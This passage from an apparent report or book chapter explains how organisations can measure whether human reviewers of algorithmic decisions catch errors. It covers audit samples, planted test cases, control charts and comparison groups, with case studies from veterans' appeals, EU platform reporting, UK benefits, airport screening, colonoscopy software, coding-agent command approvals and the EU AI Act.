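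Delay also matters, and it grows steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. If cases arrive at random at an average of λ an hour, and one reviewer can finish an average of μ an hour, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1/(μ − λ) hours. For a reviewer who can finish ten cases an hour, that time is half an hour when eight cases arrive an hour, and two hours when nine and a half arrive. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* accounts for this delay in its rule for when to consult an expert. A manager could raise the threshold for review when the queue is long and lower it when reviewers have time to spare. She also has to decide what happens to a case that nobody reaches in time, because letting the algorithm's answer take effect may be harmless for a product discount but not for a fraud accusation.

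In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25 percent of developers used AI to choose which code changes deserved their attention. The study found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling a larger volume of changes, but developers with the most to review may be the ones who turn to AI, which could hide a benefit. If the AI that ranks the changes is similar to the one that wrote them, it may also miss the same faults and rank the faulty changes at the bottom of the list.

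## Checking live decisions by sampling

Every rule for choosing which cases people should review leaves some unreviewed. An organisation can estimate how many of those are wrong by drawing an *audit sample*, a random sample of live decisions that someone checks again. A few hundred checks can give a rough error rate for a caseload of any size. But the result depends on how the organisation defines an error and who checks for it, and an agency that publishes its own error rate has a reason to find few errors.

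### Why appeals and complaints mislead

Counting appeals, complaints and flagged cases takes less work than checking a sample, but these cases do not represent the rest of the caseload. A claimant who receives too much money rarely complains. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, point out that detention affects how likely an immigrant is to appeal, however flawed the order against him. Many people also lack the means to use their rights.

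The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides about 100,000 disputes over veterans' benefits a year. Kenneth Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, testified that veterans appeal fewer than 8 percent of its decisions to court (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, 2024). According to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the court sends about 80 percent of the appealed decisions back to the Board, at least in part, which is called a *remand*.

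If each remand counts as one wrong decision, the court finds about 6,400 errors in 100,000 decisions. It upholds another 1,600, and nobody tests the other 92,000. On this evidence alone, the Board's error rate could be anywhere from 6 to 98 percent. The true rate must be well below 98 percent, because many veterans won and had no reason to appeal, but the appeals can't show where in the range it lies.

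Cases that software flags as doubtful are no better as a sample, since they leave out the software's confident errors.

### Defining an error and looking for it

An agency should write down what counts as an error before it draws the sample. Agencies' definitions differ widely. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that the Social Security Administration wants decisions to be factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, also considers style and the format of citations. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) criticised the Board of Veterans' Appeals for counting formatting mistakes, which made its decisions look less accurate than they were. It is safest to count wrong outcomes, poor explanations and procedural mistakes separately, because a single rate can improve while the most serious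 kind of error becomes more common.

A computer should then pick cases at random from the complete log of final decisions, including those that took effect without review. If it picks them after the decisions are final, nobody can take extra care over the cases that will be checked. If a selected case's file is missing, staff should keep the case in the sample, since lost files may contain more mistakes than others. They can report the error rate twice, counting the missing cases once as right and once as wrong.

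The second reviewer decides each case from the information the first reviewer had, but without seeing the first decision, the algorithm's recommendation or any flag. Otherwise she will probably find too few errors. If the audit also covers written reasons, she can open the original decision after recording her own.

When the two reviewers disagree, either may be wrong, so a disagreement alone does not count as an error. A third person can settle it without knowing which answer came first. The agency should also give this person some cases on which the first two agreed, mixed in with the disputed ones, since two people can make the same mistake. Where experts still dispute the right answer, the agency can report the error rate under each view.

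### How many cases to check

The agency should report the error rate with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it. To measure a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95 percent confidence, it needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases. For a rate of 5 percent and a margin of 1 percentage point, that is about 1,825. A margin of 2 points takes only 456 cases, and a margin of half a point takes about 7,300. The size of the caseload hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so an agency with a million decisions needs no more checks than one with 100,000.

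Monthly figures from small samples vary a lot by chance. The Board of Veterans' Appeals checks about 160 drafts a month under its newer appeals process, which gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points for the month and about 1.5 for the year. Even if its true accuracy stayed at 92 percent, the measured figure could easily be 88 percent in March and 96 percent in April.

The formula doesn't work when reviewers find no errors, but a simple calculation still gives an upper limit on the error rate. If 1 percent of decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. So if reviewers find no errors in 300 cases, the error rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. In general, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed. An agency that makes 100,000 decisions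 a year could therefore still be making almost 1,000 errors a year when a sample of 300 shows none.

If the log also contains the algorithm's recommendations, the same audit gives the correction rate and the harmful-override rate. Estimating these rates requires larger samples. If the algorithm errs in 10 percent of cases, a sample of 1,825 includes about 180 wrong recommendations, which is enough to estimate the correction rate to within about 7 points.

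### Weighting an uneven sample

An agency may want to check a larger share of doubtful cases, because they contain more errors to learn from. It can do this if it weights the results afterwards. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions and checks 200 from each of two groups.

| Algorithm's confidence | Decisions | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
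| Low | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 150 |
| High | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 180 |

The overall error rate is 330 out of 10,000, or 3.3 percent. Dividing the 34 errors in the sample by the 400 checks would give 8.5 percent, which is too high because low-confidence cases make up half the sample but only a tenth of the decisions. By the weighted figures, more than half the errors are in the high-confidence group, which reviewers would never see if they checked only doubtful cases.

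The 3.3 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, and nearly all of it comes from the high-confidence group. Four errors in 200 could mean anywhere from about 50 to 450 errors among the 9,000. Checking 90 low-confidence and 310 high-confidence cases would reduce the margin to about 1.6 points for the same amount of work. An even split makes sense only if the agency particularly wants to know about the low-confidence cases.

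### When the checker makes mistakes

Second reviewers also miss errors and raise false alarms. Here, *sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions that the checker marks as wrong, and *specificity* is the share of right decisions that she marks as right. If *r* is the true error rate, the rate she reports is

$$a=r\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-r)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for *r* gives

$$r=\frac{a+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

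If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 97 percent reports errors in 8 percent of decisions, the true error rate is (0.08 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or about 5.7 percent. In 10,000 decisions, about 575 are wrong, and she catches about 517 of them. She also marks about 283 of the 9,425 correct decisions as wrong, so more than a third of the 800 errors she reports are false alarms.

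When errors are rare, the estimated true error rate depends heavily on the checkers' specificity. The same 8 percent would mean a true rate of 3.5 percent if specificity were 95 percent instead of 97, and 7.9 percent if it were 99. An agency that assumes its checkers' specificity instead of measuring it can therefore get an estimate that is far off.

The agency can avoid the assumption by having a panel re-examine some of the decisions the checker marked as wrong and some she marked as right. Suppose she checks 1,000 decisions and marks 80 as wrong. The panel re-examines all 80 and a random 200 of the other 920. If it confirms 52 errors and finds one she missed, the estimate is 52 plus 920/200, or about 57 errors in 1,000. One missed error in 200 is weak evidence about the remaining 720, so a careful agency would re-examine more of them. It could also plant cases with known answers in the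 checker's work.

### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals has used random samples for decades to measure accuracy and to correct mistakes before decisions go out. For years, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of judges' draft decisions and wrote a memorandum to the judge when they found a legal error. Because the drafts were chosen at random, the programme was also an experiment on the effect of review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. It found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent the case back.

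One reason is that the reviewers counted few things as errors. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a Stanford institute's account of the study, describes the standard as extremely deferential to the judges. The Board reported accuracy of 91 to 95 percent, so reviewers could have asked for changes in at most about one draft in 11. When reviewers found no error and the veteran appealed, the court still remanded the decision nearly three-quarters of the time.

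The Board also had little incentive to find more errors. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, and SIEPR notes that performance figures affected the Board's funding. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme probably failed by design, because achieving a good accuracy score conflicted with correcting errors. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, which David Ames, a former head of the review office, wrote with Handan-Nader and colleagues, states more bluntly that the Board used the programme to placate Congress.

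The Board disputes that remands show bad decisions. Arnold told the House committee that most remands are like settlements between lawyers and require only a fuller explanation. He said that when the court's judges rule on the merits, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse one or two dozen. He is right that a remand does not prove that the veteran should have won. But the judges rule on the cases that the lawyers did not settle, which are probably those in which the Board's decision was easiest to defend. Court officials also told GAO that the two sides generally acknowledge a factual or legal error or a need for more information when they agree to a remand.

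In the experiment, reviewing a draft did little to reduce its chance of being remanded. The experiment can't show whether the prospect of review made judges more careful with every draft, because all drafts had the same chance of being selected.

GAO's later figures show how much a precise estimate can leave out. In 2022 the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer process, or 8.1 percent. This implies that between 1,620 and 2,220 of all 23,529 such decisions had errors. But reviewers count only errors that they consider "undebatable", and only if most of the team and its chief agree. The range accounts for chance in the sampling but excludes every debatable error. The Board also did not check whether judges corrected the errors before the decisions went out. A single official calculated the rate, and the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years that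 GAO examined.

The Board has since written down its procedure, had a second official certify the figures and renamed its accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate". Judges must now say whether they will correct each error, and GAO reports that most do. The Board still refuses to study whether different judges decide similar cases alike because it says this could threaten their independence. If a second judge reviewed cases without seeing the first judge's decision, the Board could measure how often judges disagree without telling any of them how to decide.

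### The error rates that online platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how they moderate content, including the accuracy and error rates of their automated tools. The first reports were difficult to compare (Miller, 2023, *First Transparency Reports Under Digital Services Act Are Difficult to Compare*). Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine?* explains that the platforms measured different things. TikTok's error rate was the share of videos and ads that it reinstated after an appeal. X reported how often it overturned suspensions, whether or not software had made them. Amazon, Bing and Snapchat did not separate automated decisions from others.

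Rates based on appeals depend on how easy it is to appeal. In an invented example, two platforms each remove 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly.

| | Platform A: easy to appeal | Platform B: hard to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Reinstated | 3,000 | 500 |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 3% | 0.5% |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 30% | 50% |

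A and B are equally accurate, but B looks six times as accurate as A by the first measure, and A looks better by the second. Neither measure includes the harmful posts that the software left up, because few people appeal against those.

Some of this could improve with a common reporting format. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced that the first reports in this format were due in late February 2026. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* lists what the new template covers, including the share of decisions that software made or helped to make, indicators of its accuracy, and the results of complaints. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that a fixed template may encourage cosmetic compliance and hide real differences between platforms. That concern is reasonable for descriptions of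 policy, but error rates can be compared only if everyone calculates them in the same way.

A common format also can't make up for missing checks. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counts of an automated system's actions can never reveal its mistakes, because a person has to judge whether each action was right. Platforms could have blind reviewers check random samples of removed posts and of posts left up, then weight the two samples as in the earlier example. Zornetta (2026) argues that outsiders must be able to verify what platforms publish, and regards the audits required by Article 37 as one of the DSA's most important innovations. An auditor who drew a fresh sample and had different reviewers check it would test the published rate much better than one who only confirmed the arithmetic.

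### Random checks beside flagged ones in British benefits

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates fraud and error in benefit payments by checking samples of claims. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026), these checks covered benefits that made up 91 percent of spending in 2025–26. When the department does not measure a benefit in a given year, it reuses the last rate, which saves work but can't show whether fraud and error have changed since then. For a benefit it has never measured, it usually borrows the rate of a similar one.

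The department also uses random checks to test an algorithm. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. A machine-learning model flags high-risk requests, and staff decide whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* compares staff decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on a random sample, and reports that in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. Without the random sample, the department could not tell whether staff would have rejected just as many requests chosen at random.

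Even when flagged requests are three times as likely to be fraudulent as the average request, the model may flag mostly honest people and miss most fraud. If 2 percent of all requests were fraudulent, about 6 percent of flagged ones would be, so about 94 of every 100 people flagged would be honest. If the model flagged 5 percent of requests, it would catch only 15 percent of all fraud. The comparison is fair only if staff can't tell which requests the model flagged, because otherwise they may search those harder.

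In a letter to MPs, the department's permanent secretary wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, because staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes him as saying that wider improvements in controls had indirectly prevented far more fraud, a claim that is harder to verify. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the letter says that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advances are fraudulent, and that its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from zero to £60 million.

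DWP paid 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion, so the estimate's range is 7.5 percentage points wide. If about 4 percent were fraudulent and most advances were of similar size, checking roughly 1,500 at random would narrow the range to about 2 points, or £16 million. Investigators would still miss some fraud, so DWP would also have to correct for their mistakes.

### Keeping some cases free of the algorithm

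An audit sample shows how many decisions are wrong, but not how many would have been wrong without the algorithm. To find that out, an organisation can run what amounts to a continuous randomised trial. It keeps a *standing comparison group*, a small random share of cases that people still decide without the algorithm's help, and the same blind reviewers check samples from this group and from the cases decided with the algorithm.

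Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that American agencies use "prospective benchmarking" to test their software. For example, the Social Security Administration would turn off Insight, which flags possible errors in draft disability decisions, for a random set of cases and compare the results with those from cases where it stayed on. The agency had judged another tool, which groups similar cases, by comparing offices that chose to adopt it with offices that refused. Any gain could therefore have come from more enthusiastic managers at the adopting offices rather than from the tool.

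They see other advantages too. An agency that buys software from a contractor can hold the contractor to a performance standard without access to the code. Decisions made without the tool provide fresh data for updating it when the cases change. Some staff also keep the skill to decide cases themselves, which the agency will need if the tool fails.

The main ethical objection is that people in the comparison group lose the benefit of a tool that may work. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 5 percent of them without the tool as a comparison group. If the tool lowers the error rate from 8 to 5 percent, the 500 people in that group suffer 15 extra errors a year. If it instead raises the rate to 11 percent, the other 9,500 people suffer 285 extra errors a year, and without a comparison group the agency may never find out. Engstrom and Ho accept that the case for a comparison group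 weakens once a tool is well validated.

Detecting a fall from 8 to 5 percent with 80 percent power requires about 1,050 checked cases in each group, which would take two years to collect for the comparison group in this example. It would make more sense to start with a larger share, say 20 percent, and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Where working without the tool would be dangerous, staff could record a decision first and then see the recommendation before anything takes effect. They would still have the tool's help, but they may take less care over a first answer they can revise.

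Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that staff who have worked with the tool may no longer represent conventional review. Someone used to Insight's flags may look only for the faults it flags and miss the others. Engstrom and Ho recommend including people with long experience from before the tool arrived, but those people will eventually retire. Staff may also have a stake in the result. Those who fear for their jobs could work unusually hard on the comparison cases, and those who like the tool could make less effort. Reviewing in teams would make it harder to skew the result this way, and hiding the source of each decision from the people who check it would at least keep the checkers' own preferences out of the error count.

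Congress, the courts or the president could make agencies run such comparisons. Engstrom and Ho doubt that many agencies would run them unless required to, because officials gain more from announcing a success than from discovering a failure. They leave open how large the group should be, how often to check it, and who decides when to revise or withdraw the tool. An agency should choose who makes that decision before the results arrive, and could, for instance, choose someone who did not buy the tool.

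## Detecting change in the algorithm and in its reviewers

A trial measures how one version of an algorithm worked with one group of reviewers on the cases that arrived in certain months. If the algorithm, the reviewers or the cases later change, which is called *drift*, the result may no longer hold. An audit sample can show that the error rate has risen, but the organisation also has to find out why, because a faulty update and tired reviewers need different remedies.

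### Four sources of drift

The cases can change. A recession may bring a benefits agency applicants with long work histories, whom it has rarely seen, or a hospital may buy a new scanner. In Toronto, a different image format alone made a good model useless.

Suppliers update their software, so the algorithm can change without the organisation doing anything. An update can lead to more wrong decisions after review even if it makes the algorithm more accurate. Suppose the old version is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and reviewers who are familiar with its errors correct 60 percent of them. That leaves 4 percent of cases wrong. If the new version is wrong in 8 percent of cases but reviewers correct only 20 percent of its unfamiliar errors, 6.4 percent of cases are left wrong.

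Reviewers get tired, gain experience, lose practice or leave. Trials can measure some of these changes as the habituation and skilling effects that Wang and Baiocchi define, but reviewers keep changing after a trial ends.

The records can change too, and this is the hardest change to notice. Many organisations judge an algorithm by comparing its recommendations with the final decisions on file. Every override then counts as an error by the algorithm, and every accepted recommendation counts as a success. The algorithm's apparent error rate is therefore just the override rate:

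$$\text{apparent error rate} = e\,c + (1-e)\,s.$$

In the earlier example, reviewer B corrects 60 percent of errors and spoils 2.2 percent of right answers, which makes the apparent rate 8 percent. If he stops paying attention and corrects only 20 percent of errors and spoils 1 percent of right answers, the apparent rate falls to 2.9 percent. The algorithm seems to have improved, but the share of wrong final decisions has risen from 6 to 8.9 percent.

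If developers train the next model on these decisions, they are using *contaminated training data*. Of every 1,000 final decisions, 89 are wrong, and 80 of those repeat the old model's mistakes. Testing the new model on other records from the same period won't reveal the problem, because those records contain the same mistakes. Developers can avoid this by using answers from people who did not see the recommendation, such as the blind reviewers of an audit sample.

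### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Correction and harmful-override rates in an audit sample | Whether review still helps | A recent fall, since one month's sample contains few wrong recommendations |
| Override rate by reviewer | Someone who accepts or rejects nearly everything | Bad overrides that replace good ones |
| Time per case | Rushed work | Whether a faster reviewer has become more skilled or less careful |
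| Agreement on repeated cases | Inconsistent judgement | Mistakes that a reviewer makes every time |
| Delayed outcomes | Harm to real people | Recent problems, and outcomes that the decision prevents anyone from seeing |

Reviewer B could start reviewing like reviewer A without any change in his override rate. To measure agreement, a manager gives reviewers a case they decided some weeks earlier and compares the two answers, but a reviewer who approves everything would score 100 percent. Delayed outcomes matter most but are the last to show a change. If a fault in breast-screening software began in January 2027, the count of interval cancers would not show the fault's full effect until 2029.

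### Planted cases and control charts

*Planted cases* give faster results. These are cases with known answers that a manager places among a reviewer's ordinary work, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one, as in the experiments described earlier. The software must remove each planted case before anyone acts on it.

Monthly results vary by chance, so a team needs a rule for telling an ordinary bad month from a real decline. Factories have used *control charts* for this since the 1920s. Suppose reviewers normally catch 80 percent of planted errors, and their manager plants 50 a month. The team sets up the chart in three steps:

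1. Calculate how much the monthly rate varies by chance. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/50}$, or 5.7 percentage points.
2. Subtract three standard deviations from the normal rate. This gives a lower limit of about 63 percent.
3. Plot the rate every month, and investigate if it falls below the limit. Here that means reviewers caught 31 or fewer of the 50.

If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 400 months. If the true rate falls to 60 percent, the alarm goes off in about two months out of three. With only 10 planted errors a month, the limit drops to 42 percent, and the same fall triggers the alarm in about one month in six, so the average wait is six months instead of one and a half.

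Smaller declines take longer to detect. If the true rate falls to 70 percent, even the chart with 50 planted errors has only a one in seven chance of an alarm each month. A *cumulative-sum chart* is quicker because it adds up the evidence over several months. Reviewers who catch 80 percent miss 10 errors in 50, and those who catch 70 percent miss 15. The team picks a number in between, say 12, and keeps a running total of the misses above it. A month with fewer than 12 misses lowers the total, but never below zero. If $m_t$ is the number of misses in month *t*, the total is

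$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+m_t-12).$$

The team investigates when the total reaches 10.

| Month | Errors missed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 0 |
| February | 13 | 1 |
| March | 15 | 4 |
| April | 14 | 6 |
| May | 16 | 10 (alarm) |

The ordinary chart needs 19 misses in a single month to signal, so it would not have signaled at any point. With these settings, the cumulative chart gives false alarms about as rarely as the ordinary chart, but it detects a fall to 70 percent after about four months on average instead of seven. The ordinary chart detects a fall to 60 percent slightly sooner. A team can run both if it accepts more false alarms.

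These figures assume that the planted cases are equally hard every month and that the normal rate is 80 percent. An estimate from 100 cases could be wrong by 8 points either way. If the normal rate were 74 percent, false alarms would occur in about one month in 25.

A chart for the whole team can also hide one failing reviewer. If one of ten reviewers stops catching any errors, the team's catch rate falls only from 80 to 72 percent. But with 50 planted errors a month, each reviewer gets only five, so judging individuals takes a year or more.

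### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted cases for many years. Software inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the scans of 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the software had inserted a threat. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the false image. Real bombs are too rare to measure screeners' performance, so the false images are used instead. They are also meant to keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see.

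*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. It estimated the *reliability* of the screeners' scores, meaning the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. Testing experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person tested. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener in the first six months and 324 in the last six, and 82 percent of screeners had not seen 324.

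More images were needed to tell good screeners from very good ones, because most screeners now caught nearly all of them. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have remembered the images, since the airport was certain to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 percent.

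They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a test. But screeners caught only 79 percent of the real items, a lower share than they caught of the false images. Planted cases are therefore better for comparing people and tracking changes than for estimating how many real errors reviewers catch.

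One reason may be that some images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and about a third looked unrealistic. For example, a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons.

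If reviewers recognise a share *g* of the planted errors and always catch those, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate}=g+(1-g)\times\text{true rate}.$$

If reviewers recognise a third of the planted errors as tests, catch all of those and score 80 percent overall, they catch only 70 percent of the errors they don't recognise. That rate would have to fall to 40 percent before the overall score fell to 60. Managers can make planted errors harder to recognise by using the tool's own past errors, sending them through the same software as real cases and never showing the same one twice to the same person.

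Reviewers can also draw the wrong conclusion from planted cases. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system reports no false image, screeners may assume the bag is safe.

### Colonoscopy without the software

In a *colonoscopy*, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced such software in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

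The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, the share was 25.3 percent. Anyone who compared only the later months would credit the software with a gain of 2.9 points, even though the rate with it was 3.1 points lower than before its introduction. The 3.1-point difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

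The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation and other changes in the mix of patients could still explain it.

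The fall was also very uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. The rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck.

A later study found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

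| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. But every doctor went through the three phases in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among beginners. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent.

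The two studies do not settle whether the software weakens doctors' skills. A hospital can test this by recording doctors' unassisted results before the launch and then switching the software off on randomly chosen days. Without the pre-launch figures, the Polish centres would have seen only the apparent gain.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Reviewers can also become less careful within a single session. A *coding agent* is a language model that writes and runs code, and many ask the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes.

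Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 1 percent of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Anthropic therefore ran a test with planted cases. It showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so no dangerous command ran.

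Anthropic published these figures to support changing its product to use an automated check by default instead of asking the user. The check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But the post does not report how many safe commands the testers or the check wrongly blocked in this experiment, so readers cannot calculate the harmful-override rate. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. The decline over a session could partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since people who approve without reading get there sooner.

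Approval rates also leave out the requests that users never see. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. An organisation should therefore record what share of cases still reaches a person. It should also compare reviewers' results on planted cases at the start and end of a shift.

### Acting on an alarm

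Before the launch, the organisation should name one person who receives the alarms and can switch the tool off without permission from the department that bought it. That person needs the supplier's help to restore old software and a supervisor's help to change the reviewers' hours.

It makes sense to check the measurement first, since this month's planted cases may have been harder. The next step is to run a stored set of old cases through the algorithm and compare its answers with those it gave at launch. A language model can answer the same case differently each time, so it needs several runs both at launch and now.

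| What the checks show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the stored cases | An update | Restore the old version, or test the new one silently |
| The same answers, but more wrong recommendations in the audit sample | New kinds of cases | Send those cases to people and retrain the model |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Fatigue, haste or too much trust | Change the workload and give reviewers practice without the tool |
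| The algorithm looks better against final decisions but not in the audit sample | Contaminated records | Keep those decisions out of training and testing |

Shorter sessions may help tired reviewers. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time, but little is known about how their performance changes over time, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

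Whether to pause the tool during the investigation depends on how accurate staff would be without it. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a week and its error rate has risen from 5 to 8 percent. If staff alone would err in 10 percent of cases, a pause would add 20 errors a week, and adding a second reviewer is probably a better temporary measure. If they would err in 6 percent, a pause would prevent 20. The agency needs a recent estimate of the error rate for staff alone, because they may have fallen out of practice since the trial. When the new errors are severe, such as false accusations of fraud, the agency should pause the tool before investigating.

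A retrained or updated model makes different mistakes, so the old trial no longer shows how well reviewers correct them. The organisation should first run the new version without showing reviewers its output, then insert some of its errors into the cases they review. If reviewers catch far fewer errors than before, the organisation needs to run a new trial. Contracts should require suppliers to announce updates and keep the old version available, and the log should record which version produced each recommendation.

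### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for *high-risk* systems. The National Law Review lists uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them. Three articles matter most here:

- Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.
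- Article 26 requires organisations that use them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities.
- Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life.

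An amendment postponed many of these duties. Most obligations in Chapter III, which contains Articles 14 and 26, will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FPF, a privacy think tank, gives the date for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, as August 2028 in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Older systems that public authorities use have until August 2030. The delay does not by itself change the date for Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But Article 72 requires suppliers to check compliance with Chapter III, so it will probably have little effect until those rules apply.

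None of the three articles sets a minimum correction rate or requires anyone to measure how often reviewers correct errors. An organisation could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and follow the supplier's instructions, and the reviewers could still approve nearly every error. Article 26 also lets users delete logs after six months unless other laws require them to keep the logs longer. If an outcome takes two years to become known, the logs may be deleted before anyone can compare them with it.

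Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and colleagues, who argue that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. The Act deals mainly with power and knowledge, which a reviewer may have plenty of even when tired or bored.

EU aviation rules are stricter. At many airports, a screener who catches too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before inspecting bags again. Regulators could require something similar for reviewers of high-risk AI, at least where they see enough cases for a reliable score.
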